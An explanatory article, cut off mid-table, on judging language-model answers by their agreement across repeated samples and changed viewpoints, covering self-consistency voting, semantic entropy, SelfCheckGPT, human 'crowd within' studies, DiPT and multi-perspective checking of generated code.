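# Checking a language model's answers against each other from different viewpoints

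## Sampling a model's answers and measuring agreement

A large language model is a program that answers a question by continuing a text, and it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers use this variability to check the model's answers. They ask several times and compare the results, sometimes repeating the prompt word for word and sometimes changing the viewpoint. Changing the viewpoint means deliberately putting or approaching the question differently, in a way that should leave the correct answer the same or alter it in a known way. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, unless the new viewpoint changed the question itself. People often take agreement as a sign of correctness, and the check is appealing because it needs no answer key or outside source of facts. How much trust the agreement deserves depends first on why the answers vary and how researchers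 count them.

### Why one prompt yields several answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next token. Picking tokens at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a sample is one answer drawn this way. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

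The temperature setting, T, controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the more likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, even slight randomness adds up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a 99% chance of being picked at each of 600 steps, only about one answer in 400 would use the most likely token at every step. Two long chains of reasoning therefore almost never match word for word, even when they reach the same conclusion.

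A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes 1,000 requests to one model at temperature 0, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many other requests there are, can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Since computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. With arithmetic that did not depend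 on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

### Voting on the final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the variation between samples in a method called self-consistency, which samples the same prompt many times and returns the most common final answer. The prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written out before the answer, so the model also writes out its reasoning first. The software draws the samples at a temperature above zero and keeps only the final answer from each. This is a plurality vote, since the winning answer may appear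 in well under half of the samples, although the literature usually calls it majority voting.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist named Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that. Both chains reached 25, and because only the final answers are counted, they are two votes for the same number. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains, even when they differ, tend to agree on an answer more than faulty chains do.

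Their best-known result is now mainly of historical interest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's model PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the sample, averaged per token, gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting. This second finding has held up in Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the simple vote after correction for the number of tests.

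The gain has shrunk on problems that strong models find easy. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition-style mathematics. A single sample was right 98% of the time, and fifteen samples raised that to 99.6% while using about fifteen times as many tokens. The study is small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer where Wang and colleagues had counted answers, but neither method could add more than two percentage points to 98%. On hard questions, voting can do harm. As samples accumulate, the vote approaches the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give to that prompt. If that answer is wrong, further samples only make the wrong result more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting did harm on most questions of a difficult science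 test for two small models.

### Putting a number on agreement

We can also use the samples to measure confidence. The agreement share is the fraction of samples that agree with the winning answer. If ten samples of the cycling problem give 25 six times, 40 three times and 15 once, the agreement share is 6/10, or 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that this fraction correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating low agreement as a warning.

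The agreement share ignores how the losing votes fall. Entropy takes them into account. If pᵢ is the fraction of samples that give answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and for the split of 6, 3 and 1 it comes to

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity is 1.30 bits. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have the maximum for ten samples, ln 10 or about 2.30. Samples with the same agreement share can have different entropies. For example, a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.23, while a split of 6 and 4 has the same share but an entropy of only 0.67, even though the vote is much closer. Low entropy therefore means that the samples concentrate on few answers, but the second most common answer may still be close behind the most common one.

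Both numbers are estimates from a few samples, and small samples tend to make the model look more consistent than it is. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, proves this for yes-or-no questions. He defines the self-consistency error as the probability that a new sample disagrees with the model's most probable answer, so the agreement share estimates one minus that error. He shows that the estimated error tends to be too low, and that the bias is worst when the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. Its true agreement is then 0.5, but one answer usually leads by chance in ten samples, and the average agreement share over many sets of ten is about 0.62. An agreement share of 0.6 from ten samples is therefore about what a model with no preference between yes and no would produce. Nowak's error measures only how consistently a model repeats itself, so linking it to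 correctness requires separate evidence.

### When equal answers differ in wording

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but in free text a program that compares strings will treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate the problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* with a question about the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two that mean the same gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. They call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

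In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method into the form that most later work cites. They first sample ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1. They treat the low-temperature answer as the model's best answer and grade it.

The method then groups the answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. A second language model judges this, and it is shown the question too because "Paris" is not a claim on its own. Requiring entailment in both directions keeps "1 October 1998" separate from "1998", since the full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date. A new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group, and it starts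 its own group if it matches none.

The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. If a company does not reveal token probabilities, a discrete version uses the number of samples in each group instead. When ten free-text answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.90, as in the cycling example.

The method can group answers wrongly. Asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers into separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty, even though it didn't matter. Long passages are also hard to group, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. For these, Farquhar and colleagues broke each biography into single claims, had a model write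 questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions.

They judged the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. They claimed only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw might have produced something else. If the model repeats the same error every time, which is called a self-consistent error, the entropy stays low. Althoubi cites a test by Tan and colleagues (2025) that isolates such cases, with fifteen samples per question all giving the same wrong answer. The AUROC of semantic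 entropy was 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance, against 0.88 on errors where the samples varied.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, an earlier method for free text, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) try to identify which sentences of a main response, usually a paragraph, the model made up. They draw 20 further responses to the same prompt and compare each sentence of the main response with each of the 20. They tried five ways of comparing, including word counts, a similarity score and a classifier that detects contradictions. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether the sampled passage supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 passages support scores 0.3.

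Semantic entropy describes the spread of answers to a question, while SelfCheckGPT marks suspect sentences in one given text. SelfCheckGPT forms no groups and needs no probabilities, but it counts a true detail as unsupported if the other passages happen to leave it out. The variant with the contradiction classifier reduces this problem by ignoring the category "neutral". On 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 wrote about people with Wikipedia entries, the variant that asks a model reached an area of 93.4 under the precision-recall curve for finding false sentences, and the classifier variant was nearly as accurate. Random guessing already scores 73.0 on this measure, because 73% of the sentences were false.

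By 2026 neither method led the field. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors of false output on 17 datasets with four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), using five samples wherever a method needed several. Averaged over the question-answering sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 depending on the model, SelfCheckGPT with the contradiction classifier had 0.63 to 0.74, and perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, had 0.67 to 0.76. The drop from 0.79 does not refute the earlier result, because Farquhar and colleagues drew twice as many samples and withheld the background passages that came with some of their questions in order to provoke confabulation, while the newer benchmark includes multiple choice and reading comprehension. It does show that the method's advantage depends on the setting. No family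 of detectors performed best in every setting, and those that rely on repeated generation consistently took more computation.

### Repetition, coherence and correctness

The word "consistent" covers several properties that this kind of research needs to distinguish. Repetition means a model gives the same answer again. Logical coherence means a set of answers can all be true together or, if they are probabilities, that they obey the rules of probability. Correctness means an answer is true.

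Australia's capital is Canberra, and its federal parliament sits there. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital in all ten samples. Asked separately, ten times each, it always places parliament in Canberra and always affirms that parliament sits in the capital. The model repeats each answer every time, but the three answers cannot all be true. Now suppose instead that one sample puts both the capital and parliament in Sydney and the next puts both in Melbourne. Each sample is coherent, but the two disagree and both are wrong. Or suppose that one sample in ten names Canberra as the capital and the other nine name various other cities. The one correct answer is then contradicted by every other sample.

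True statements never contradict one another, so an incoherent set must contain a falsehood, and we can tell this without knowing the truth about Australia. But a coherent set can still be false. An agreement share measures only how often the model repeats an answer.

Published work does not always use the terms this way. *SAC3* (2023) points out that an older definition of self-consistency is giving the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Wang and colleagues did not reword their questions, so "the model is self-consistent" can describe the results of two different experiments.

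### What a viewpoint adds

Repeatedly sampling a model's answers to one prompt draws from a single distribution. More samples give a better estimate of that distribution, but they don't show how the model would answer a slightly different prompt. If the wording of the question makes a mistake more likely, it does so in every sample. Changing the viewpoint, whether through the role, method, wording, side taken or form of output, changes the distribution, so a mistake that depended on the original prompt may show up as a disagreement.

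*SAC3* illustrates this with the number 3691, which is prime. A model answers that it is not prime, and gives the same answer when the question is repeated. When the question is put in another form, the same model answers that 3691 "can only be divided by 1 and 3691". Resampling would have given the wrong answer a high agreement share, while rephrasing the question produces a contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method varied only the random draw, suggested extending it to rephrased questions and counterfactual scenarios, as a kind of cross-examination.

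Comparing answers from different viewpoints gives more information than resampling one prompt, but when the answers disagree, someone has to check that both prompts asked the same question, which resampling guarantees. Changing the viewpoint also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a false belief that does not depend on the prompt will persist.

### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from two sets of questions with very different answer formats.

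GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing yields 25%. Domain experts wrote the questions to resist a web search, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, while people who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. By Bahuguna's count, 93 of these are in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology.

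GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists a top score of 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI has archived the test because performance has saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). A model that scores 96.3% misses about seven questions, which is too few to learn much about its wrong answers. Smaller models still make enough mistakes to study.

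The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students who did well in earlier rounds. It has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and each answer is an integer from 0 to 999, according to *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)* by the MAA, which organises the contest. Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* calls guessing "almost futile" and says the problems generally get harder as the exam goes on.

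The answer format changes what a given level of agreement means. With four options, ten samples must put at least three votes on some option, so the agreement share cannot fall below 0.3, and two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time. On the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, random guesses would almost never match. Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same question from the open model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, matched 65% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 14% of the time on the AIME. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 77% and 26%. Even 14% is far more than chance would give on the AIME, so the model's wrong answers there tend to fall on the same few numbers.

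## Ways to obtain answers from different viewpoints

There are several ways to ask a question from a new viewpoint. The cycling problem is a convenient example because it is easy to see how one gets the correct answer, 25 miles, and the tempting wrong answer, 40 miles.

### Six changes to one question

The original prompt might be: "Henry cycles 60 miles. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops?" Each row of the table changes this prompt in one way.

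| Viewpoint | Sample prompt | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "On a 60-mile ride, Henry's second stop is 15 miles short of the finish and his first is 20 miles from the start. How many miles lie between them?" | The facts and the quantity asked for |
| Order of options | The original question with the options 25, 45, 40, 20 instead of 40, 20, 25, 45 | The question and the set of options |
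| Role | "You are a teacher marking homework." Then the original question | The text of the question |
| Solution method | The original question, then "Work out how far each stop is from the start, and subtract." | The text of the question |
| Case against the first answer | The original question, then "Your first answer was 40. Assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again." | The text of the question |
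| Language | "Henry parcourt 60 miles à vélo. Il s'arrête après 20 miles, puis à 15 miles de l'arrivée. Quelle distance sépare les deux arrêts ?" | The facts, the units and the quantity asked for |

Rewording can expose a mistake that depends on one phrasing. The model that answered 40 never used the last 15 miles, and it may use them if the reworded question mentions them first. But a paraphrase that looks harmless can change the question. The correct answer to "How far did Henry ride after his first stop?" is 40, so a model that answers 25 to the original and 40 to this version has made no mistake. *DiPT* (Just, Dabas and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with automatically produced paraphrases. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step on a reading test called CosmosQA, its accuracy fell from 79% on the original questions to 70% on the paraphrased ones. A few of the paraphrases had lost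 their original meaning, so the drop overstates how sensitive the model was to wording.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can expose a model's preference for a position or a letter. A model that always picks option A has a perfect agreement share if the order never changes. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. Over those four rotations, the same model would give four different answers. The software has to compare the text of the chosen options, since the letter should change when an option moves. Options that refer to others, such as "both A and B" or "none of the above", can stop making sense after reordering.

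A role should make no difference in arithmetic, so if a model gives a different answer when told to respond as a teacher, at least one of the two answers is wrong. In other subjects, a role can expose an unstated assumption about who is asking, but it can also change the correct answer. For example, a botanist and a cook can disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit and both be right. A role can also cause mistakes, since a model told to answer as a seven-year-old may get a sum wrong to imitate a child.

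Prescribing a method helps to catch errors specific to one way of working. The prompt in the table asks for one of the two routes that led to 25 earlier, and a second prompt could ask for the other. But an unsuitable method changes the answer. If the prompt says to round every distance to the nearest ten first, 15 becomes 20 and the stops end up 20 miles apart. A method can also reveal too much of the solution. "Subtract both end stretches" supplies the step that the model had missed, so the corrected answer comes more from the prompt writer than from the model checking its work. In programming, a solution, a specification and a set of tests can serve a similar purpose, as different forms of output for the same task.

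Asking the model to argue against the first answer directs it to what it may have overlooked, here the unused 15 miles. But if the first answer was 25, the prompt contains a false statement, and a model that accepts it will replace a right answer with a wrong one. The disagreement then shows only that the model accepted the false statement. A neutral prompt would ask whether the answer is correct and, if not, what the correct one is.

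Translating a question can expose a mistake tied to its wording, or to facts that the model handles better in one language than in another. But translators also adapt details. A French version might convert the 60 miles to about 97 kilometres, making the correct answer about 40 kilometres. A program that compares only the numbers would match that with the wrong English answer of 40 miles. Some questions also have different natural answers in different languages. For example, 911 is probably the wrong answer for someone who asks in French which number to call in an emergency.

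All six changes should normally leave the answer unchanged. Other changes should alter it in a known way. For example, negating a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer, and swapping the two parties to a dispute should swap the verdict.

### The crowd within

Psychologists have tried similar methods on people. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked participants eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question. One group of 255 people gave it immediately, and another group of 173 gave it three weeks later.

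*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists the results as mean squared errors, the squared misses averaged over the eight questions. In the immediate group, the error was 555 for the first guesses, 638 for the second and 508 for the average of the two. In the delayed group, the figures were 542, 610 and 447. Averaging therefore cut the error of the first guess by 8% without a delay and by 18% with one. The second guesses were worse than the first, so participants had evidently not looked up the answers in between. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance, and averaging helped in both conditions again. They had 471 participants in the immediate condition and 140 in the delayed one, more than the required minimum even after their *Corrigendum* (2015) raised it.

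It may seem odd that adding a worse guess improves the result. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain it with a true value of 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 lie on opposite sides of the truth and average to 95, closer than either. Suppose that the first guess is too high by e and the second misses by d, where a negative d means that it is too low. The average misses by (e + d)/2, which is a smaller miss than e whenever

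−3e < d < e.

A second guess on the other side of the truth can still help even if it is almost three times as far off as the first.

Herzog and Hertwig tried to get a second guess from a different viewpoint out of the same person. They had 101 students at the University of Basel date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, and the students typically missed by about 131 years. Fifty of them then saw their first dates again, with instructions to assume that each was off the mark, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The other 51 guessed again without seeing their first dates. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had assumed a mistake and by 0.3% for those who had only guessed again. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have reduced it by 7.1%. The two guesses fell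 on opposite sides of the truth in 13.6% of cases with the instructions, 7.9% without them, and 17.6% when the second guess came from another student.

The advantage of the instructions depends on how one measures it. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and noticed that students who simply guessed again had repeated their first date 20% of the time, against less than 1% for the others. A repeated date counts as a gain of zero, and Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain over the 40 events, so 29 of the 51 students had a median gain of exactly zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and by that measure both groups improved by 5.1 years. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig concede that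 the result depends on the measure. They see no reason to remove the effect of repeated answers, though, because people do hesitate to change their minds and the instructions were meant to overcome that.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare prompting a model to take different viewpoints with sampling it repeatedly. An instruction to assume there is a mistake will almost automatically produce more disagreement, whether or not it brings in new information, so counting disagreements is a poor way to judge the instruction.

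Roles have also been tested on people. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to make their second estimate as someone they often disagree with, and reported more accurate averages in five experiments with 6,425 adults. A reanalysis, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, attributes the benefit to statistical models that did not properly allow for differences between questions. Later experiments suggest that the role helps on difficult questions but reduces accuracy on easier ones.

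Most of this research averages numbers rather than counting choices as a plurality vote would. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports a study closer to voting, in which participants judged three times whether photographs of unfamiliar faces matched. Combining each person's decisions improved performance.

### Separate calls and a single call

We can repeat Vul and Pashler's experiment on a model by drawing separate samples. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) drew 30 answers to questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and took the median because a few wild guesses can distort the mean. On these questions, the median was more accurate than the most common answer, the mean and a single greedy answer for all ten models they tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, the median's average error was 49% of the true value, compared with 107% for the most common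 answer and 312% for the mean. With GPT-4 the improvement was small, with an average error of 100% for the median and 104% for the greedy answer. All ten models are now old. The prompt also never changed, so this is evidence about repetition rather than viewpoints.

A model can answer from each viewpoint in a separate call or from all of them in a single call, a choice that doesn't exist in the human studies. The model can't see its answers from the other viewpoints when the calls are separate, while in a single call it generates each new answer from text that includes the earlier ones.

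Suppose that a model wrongly gives Henry's answer as 40 half the time with one method and 30% of the time with another. In separate calls, both methods give 40 in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of cases. If the model uses both methods in a single call, suppose that having just written 40 raises its chance of writing it again to 90%. Both methods then give 40 in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of cases. The wrong answers agree three times as often, although the model is no better or worse at arithmetic. Separate calls remove the first answer's influence on the second, but not the mistakes that both methods share. Asking the model to argue against a first answer removes only part of that influence, even in a separate call, because the call has to include that answer.

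Jhang tested the single-call version in November 2026 in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In the main experiment, six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave either one number or five estimates in the same response. The model gave each of the five a weight for how likely it thought that estimate was, and software computed the weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly and gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5% when asked for five estimates, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The average barely differed from the direct answer, though one example is weak evidence.

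Over the whole experiment, the effect varied by model. In one task, the prompt revealed how a situation had turned out and then asked for the probability of that outcome, so the right answer was 100%. Giving five estimates increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 10 percentage points and reduced that of Sonnet 5.5 by about 4. In another task, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant random number before asking for an estimate. Jhang measured the number's influence on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the estimate moves fully in proportion to the number. With five estimates, the influence fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in the small model Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests, not all of them about the five-estimate format, and only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error in the first task clearly exceeded the threshold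 for practical importance.

A follow-up with four models separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of averaging them. On problems that involve updating a probability in light of evidence, the mean error was 5.1 points for a direct answer, 7.8 for several estimates, 10.5 for several estimates with weights, and 0.8 when the prompt told the models to work through the arithmetic. Prescribing a method therefore helped far more than asking for more estimates. On problems that gave the success or failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall rate, several estimates reduced the error from 7.9 points to 0.1 without weights and 2.1 with them, although the gain with weights came largely from one model. Averaging the same weighted estimates equally changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so asking for weights affected the error mainly by changing what the models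 wrote.

Jhang also compared estimates made in one call with estimates made in separate calls. The probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one. In four configurations, the model's estimate for both together, relative to its estimate for one of them, was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower when it gave all its estimates in one call. This may be because the model can fit later estimates to earlier ones within a call, although Jhang cautions that the experiment does not isolate this cause. The result suggests that coherence within one response is weaker evidence than coherence across separate responses.

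However, separate calls do not necessarily give more accurate numbers. The follow-up included questions with three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The error was 8.7 points when one response had to give probabilities that added up to 100%, 7.4 when the software rescaled the probabilities afterwards, and 7.0 when each option had its own call. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, and the experiment could not confirm that any arrangement made the model's highest-probability option correct more often.

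The comparison with people is loose. Vul and Pashler's participants gained more from a second guess made three weeks later than from an immediate one, presumably because they were less tied to their first guess. Five estimates in one response are more like five guesses made in immediate succession. A new call is closer to the delayed condition because it removes the earlier answer from the model's context, and it requires no wait.

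### Two implementations from 2024

Researchers first put this into practice in 2024, with one method that uses a single model call and another that uses many. Newer methods still differ in the same way. According to Jhang, Verbalized Sampling (2025) asks the model for several candidate answers with probabilities in one response, while DiNCo (2026) estimates confidence in incompatible claims separately and then rescales the results.

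DiPT (diversified perspective-taking) uses a single call to the model. For an open question, the model is prompted to list possible methods, solve the problem with each and give a final answer. For multiple choice, it is prompted to explain whether each option is possible before choosing. By default, DiPT leaves it to the model to settle differences, and Just and colleagues found that the model often chose the majority answer. Self-Contrast compares differing answers in a separate step.

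One DiPT example is to sum the whole numbers from −27 up to, but not including, 27. The numbers from −26 to 26 cancel out, which leaves −27. The model answered 0 when asked to think step by step. With DiPT, it tried three methods and answered −27. However, its working for the first method counted 55 numbers instead of 54 and arrived at −27.5. The model still concluded that all three methods gave −27 and that this confirmed the calculation. A program that extracted and compared the three results would have found the disagreement, so it is risky to let the model report on its own consistency.

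Just and colleagues tested DiPT mainly on GPT-4 Turbo. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 85% to 89% compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA it scored 60%, the same as a vote over five ordinary samples, and combining the two gave 62%. The time per response grew more slowly than the number of approaches. Just and colleagues suggest that one approach can influence the next, so that the response reaches an answer sooner, whether or not it is correct. If so, DiPT is faster partly because its approaches are less independent.

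Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Perspective Consistency Enhances Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, a different group from the one that introduced self-consistency, used separate calls to estimate confidence in multiple-choice answers. Their prompt names one option and asks whether it is correct, and if not, which option is. GPT-4 answered this 15 times, and the fraction of answers that chose an option became the confidence in it. A second model, usually Llama 2 70B, then supplied its own probability for the option, and they combined the two:

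C = 0.8 × C(GPT-4) + 0.2 × C(second model).

If GPT-4 chose an option 12 times out of 15 and Llama gave it a probability of 0.3, the combined confidence would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

Averaged over eight sets of questions, the agreement share from ordinary repeated sampling had an AUROC of 0.78. The checking prompt raised this to 0.81, and adding the second model raised it to 0.86. Much of the improvement came from having a second model, since an earlier method that just combined ordinary sampling with another model's probability scored 0.82. Wang and colleagues report that the checking prompt beat ordinary sampling on all eight sets, but their own figures show a slight drop on OpenBookQA, from 0.813 to 0.804. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the prompt also lowered the score on business ethics from 0.835 to 0.807.

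The checking prompt and the second model affected different errors. On TruthfulQA, the checking prompt lowered GPT-4's confidence in many of its wrong answers, but the number of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9 fell sharply only when the second model was included. Wang and colleagues attribute these high-confidence errors to a persistent bias in GPT-4 that changing the prompt could not correct. The second model was not fully independent, because it first read GPT-4's notes on the question. Such notes raised Llama's accuracy on a set of medical questions from 48% to 66%, but they could also pass GPT-4's mistakes on to the model meant to catch them.

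## Checking programs against specifications and tests

Programs are easier to compare than free-text answers because software can run them and compare what they do. Software can also compare different kinds of answers. For example, a model can write a program for a task and, in a separate call, write a test for it. The test is a sample input with the output that a correct program should return. If the program returns something else, at least one of them is wrong.

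*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) chooses among a model's programs by running each one on many tests that the model also wrote. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. In one example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so its group scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks one of the first two programs.

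The method assumes that the programs and tests are sampled independently from the model, and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

### Solutions, specifications and tests

*Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) adds a third kind of output. Its method, Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency (MPSC), has the model write solutions (programs that perform the task), specifications and tests. (The method for multiple-choice questions by Wang, Wang and colleagues has a similar name but works differently.) A specification consists of a pre-condition, which every valid input must meet, and a post-condition, which relates the output to the input. For a function that returns the median of a list, the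 pre-condition might be that the list is not empty, and the post-condition that at least half of the values are no larger than the output and at least half are no smaller. Unlike a test, which covers a single input, a specification can check the output for any input without computing the right answer.

The model writes all three as ordinary Python. Each has its own prompt, which contains the task description but none of the other outputs. The software then builds a graph in which every output is a point, with an edge between any two outputs of different kinds. Each edge has a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how well the two agree:

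- Between a solution and a test, the weight is 1 if the program returns the expected output and 0 if it does not.
- Between a solution and a specification, it is the share of sample inputs on which the program satisfies the specification.
- Between a specification and a test, it is 1 if the test's input meets the pre-condition and its expected output meets the post-condition, and 0 otherwise.

Every output i then receives a score fᵢ, and the method returns the solution with the highest score. The scores have to balance two aims. One is that outputs that agree should have similar scores, on the assumption that they are either both right or both wrong. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between outputs i and j, the first loss term is

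L_inter = Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

summed over all edges. Scores of 0.4 and 0.2 on two outputs that agree fully add 0.04 to this loss, while the same scores on two outputs that never agree add nothing. The other aim is that each score should stay close to a starting value yᵢ, called the prior, which normally reflects how well the output agrees with others of its own kind:

L_intra = ½ Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

The method chooses the scores that minimise the weighted sum

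α L_inter + (1 − α) L_intra.

Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 if the average edge weight is at least 0.16 and to 0.01 otherwise, so the scores stay close to the prior when few outputs agree.

The prior has several versions. The uniform prior gives every output the same value. The lexical prior gives higher values to outputs whose text resembles that of others of the same kind. For each output, the semantic prior counts how many outputs of the same kind have identical edges, and multiplies this by the number of outputs of each other kind that the output agrees with.

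In their experiments, Huang and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the output's total edge weight before comparing it with another. The uniform prior needs this step because otherwise giving every output the same score would make both loss terms zero, and the method could not rank the outputs. After the division, outputs that agree with more of the others tend to score higher.

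### An example with a median function

Suppose the model writes three solutions for the median function. Solution A sorts the list and takes the middle value, or the average of the middle two. Solution B calls a library function that does the same. Solution C takes the middle value without sorting the list.

The model also writes two specifications. The "halves" specification is the one described above, and the "range" specification only requires the output to lie between the smallest and largest values. There are also two tests. The correct one requires an output of 4 for the list [5, 1, 4]. The faulty one requires 1 for [3, 1, 2], whose median is 2, so it contains the same mistake as Solution C.

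The software runs the solutions on two sample lists, [1, 2, 3] and [9, 2, 7], to compare them with the specifications. Solution C returns 2 for both, which satisfies the halves specification only for the first list, so that edge has a weight of 0.5. The full set of weights is:

| | Halves specification | Range specification | Correct test | Faulty test |
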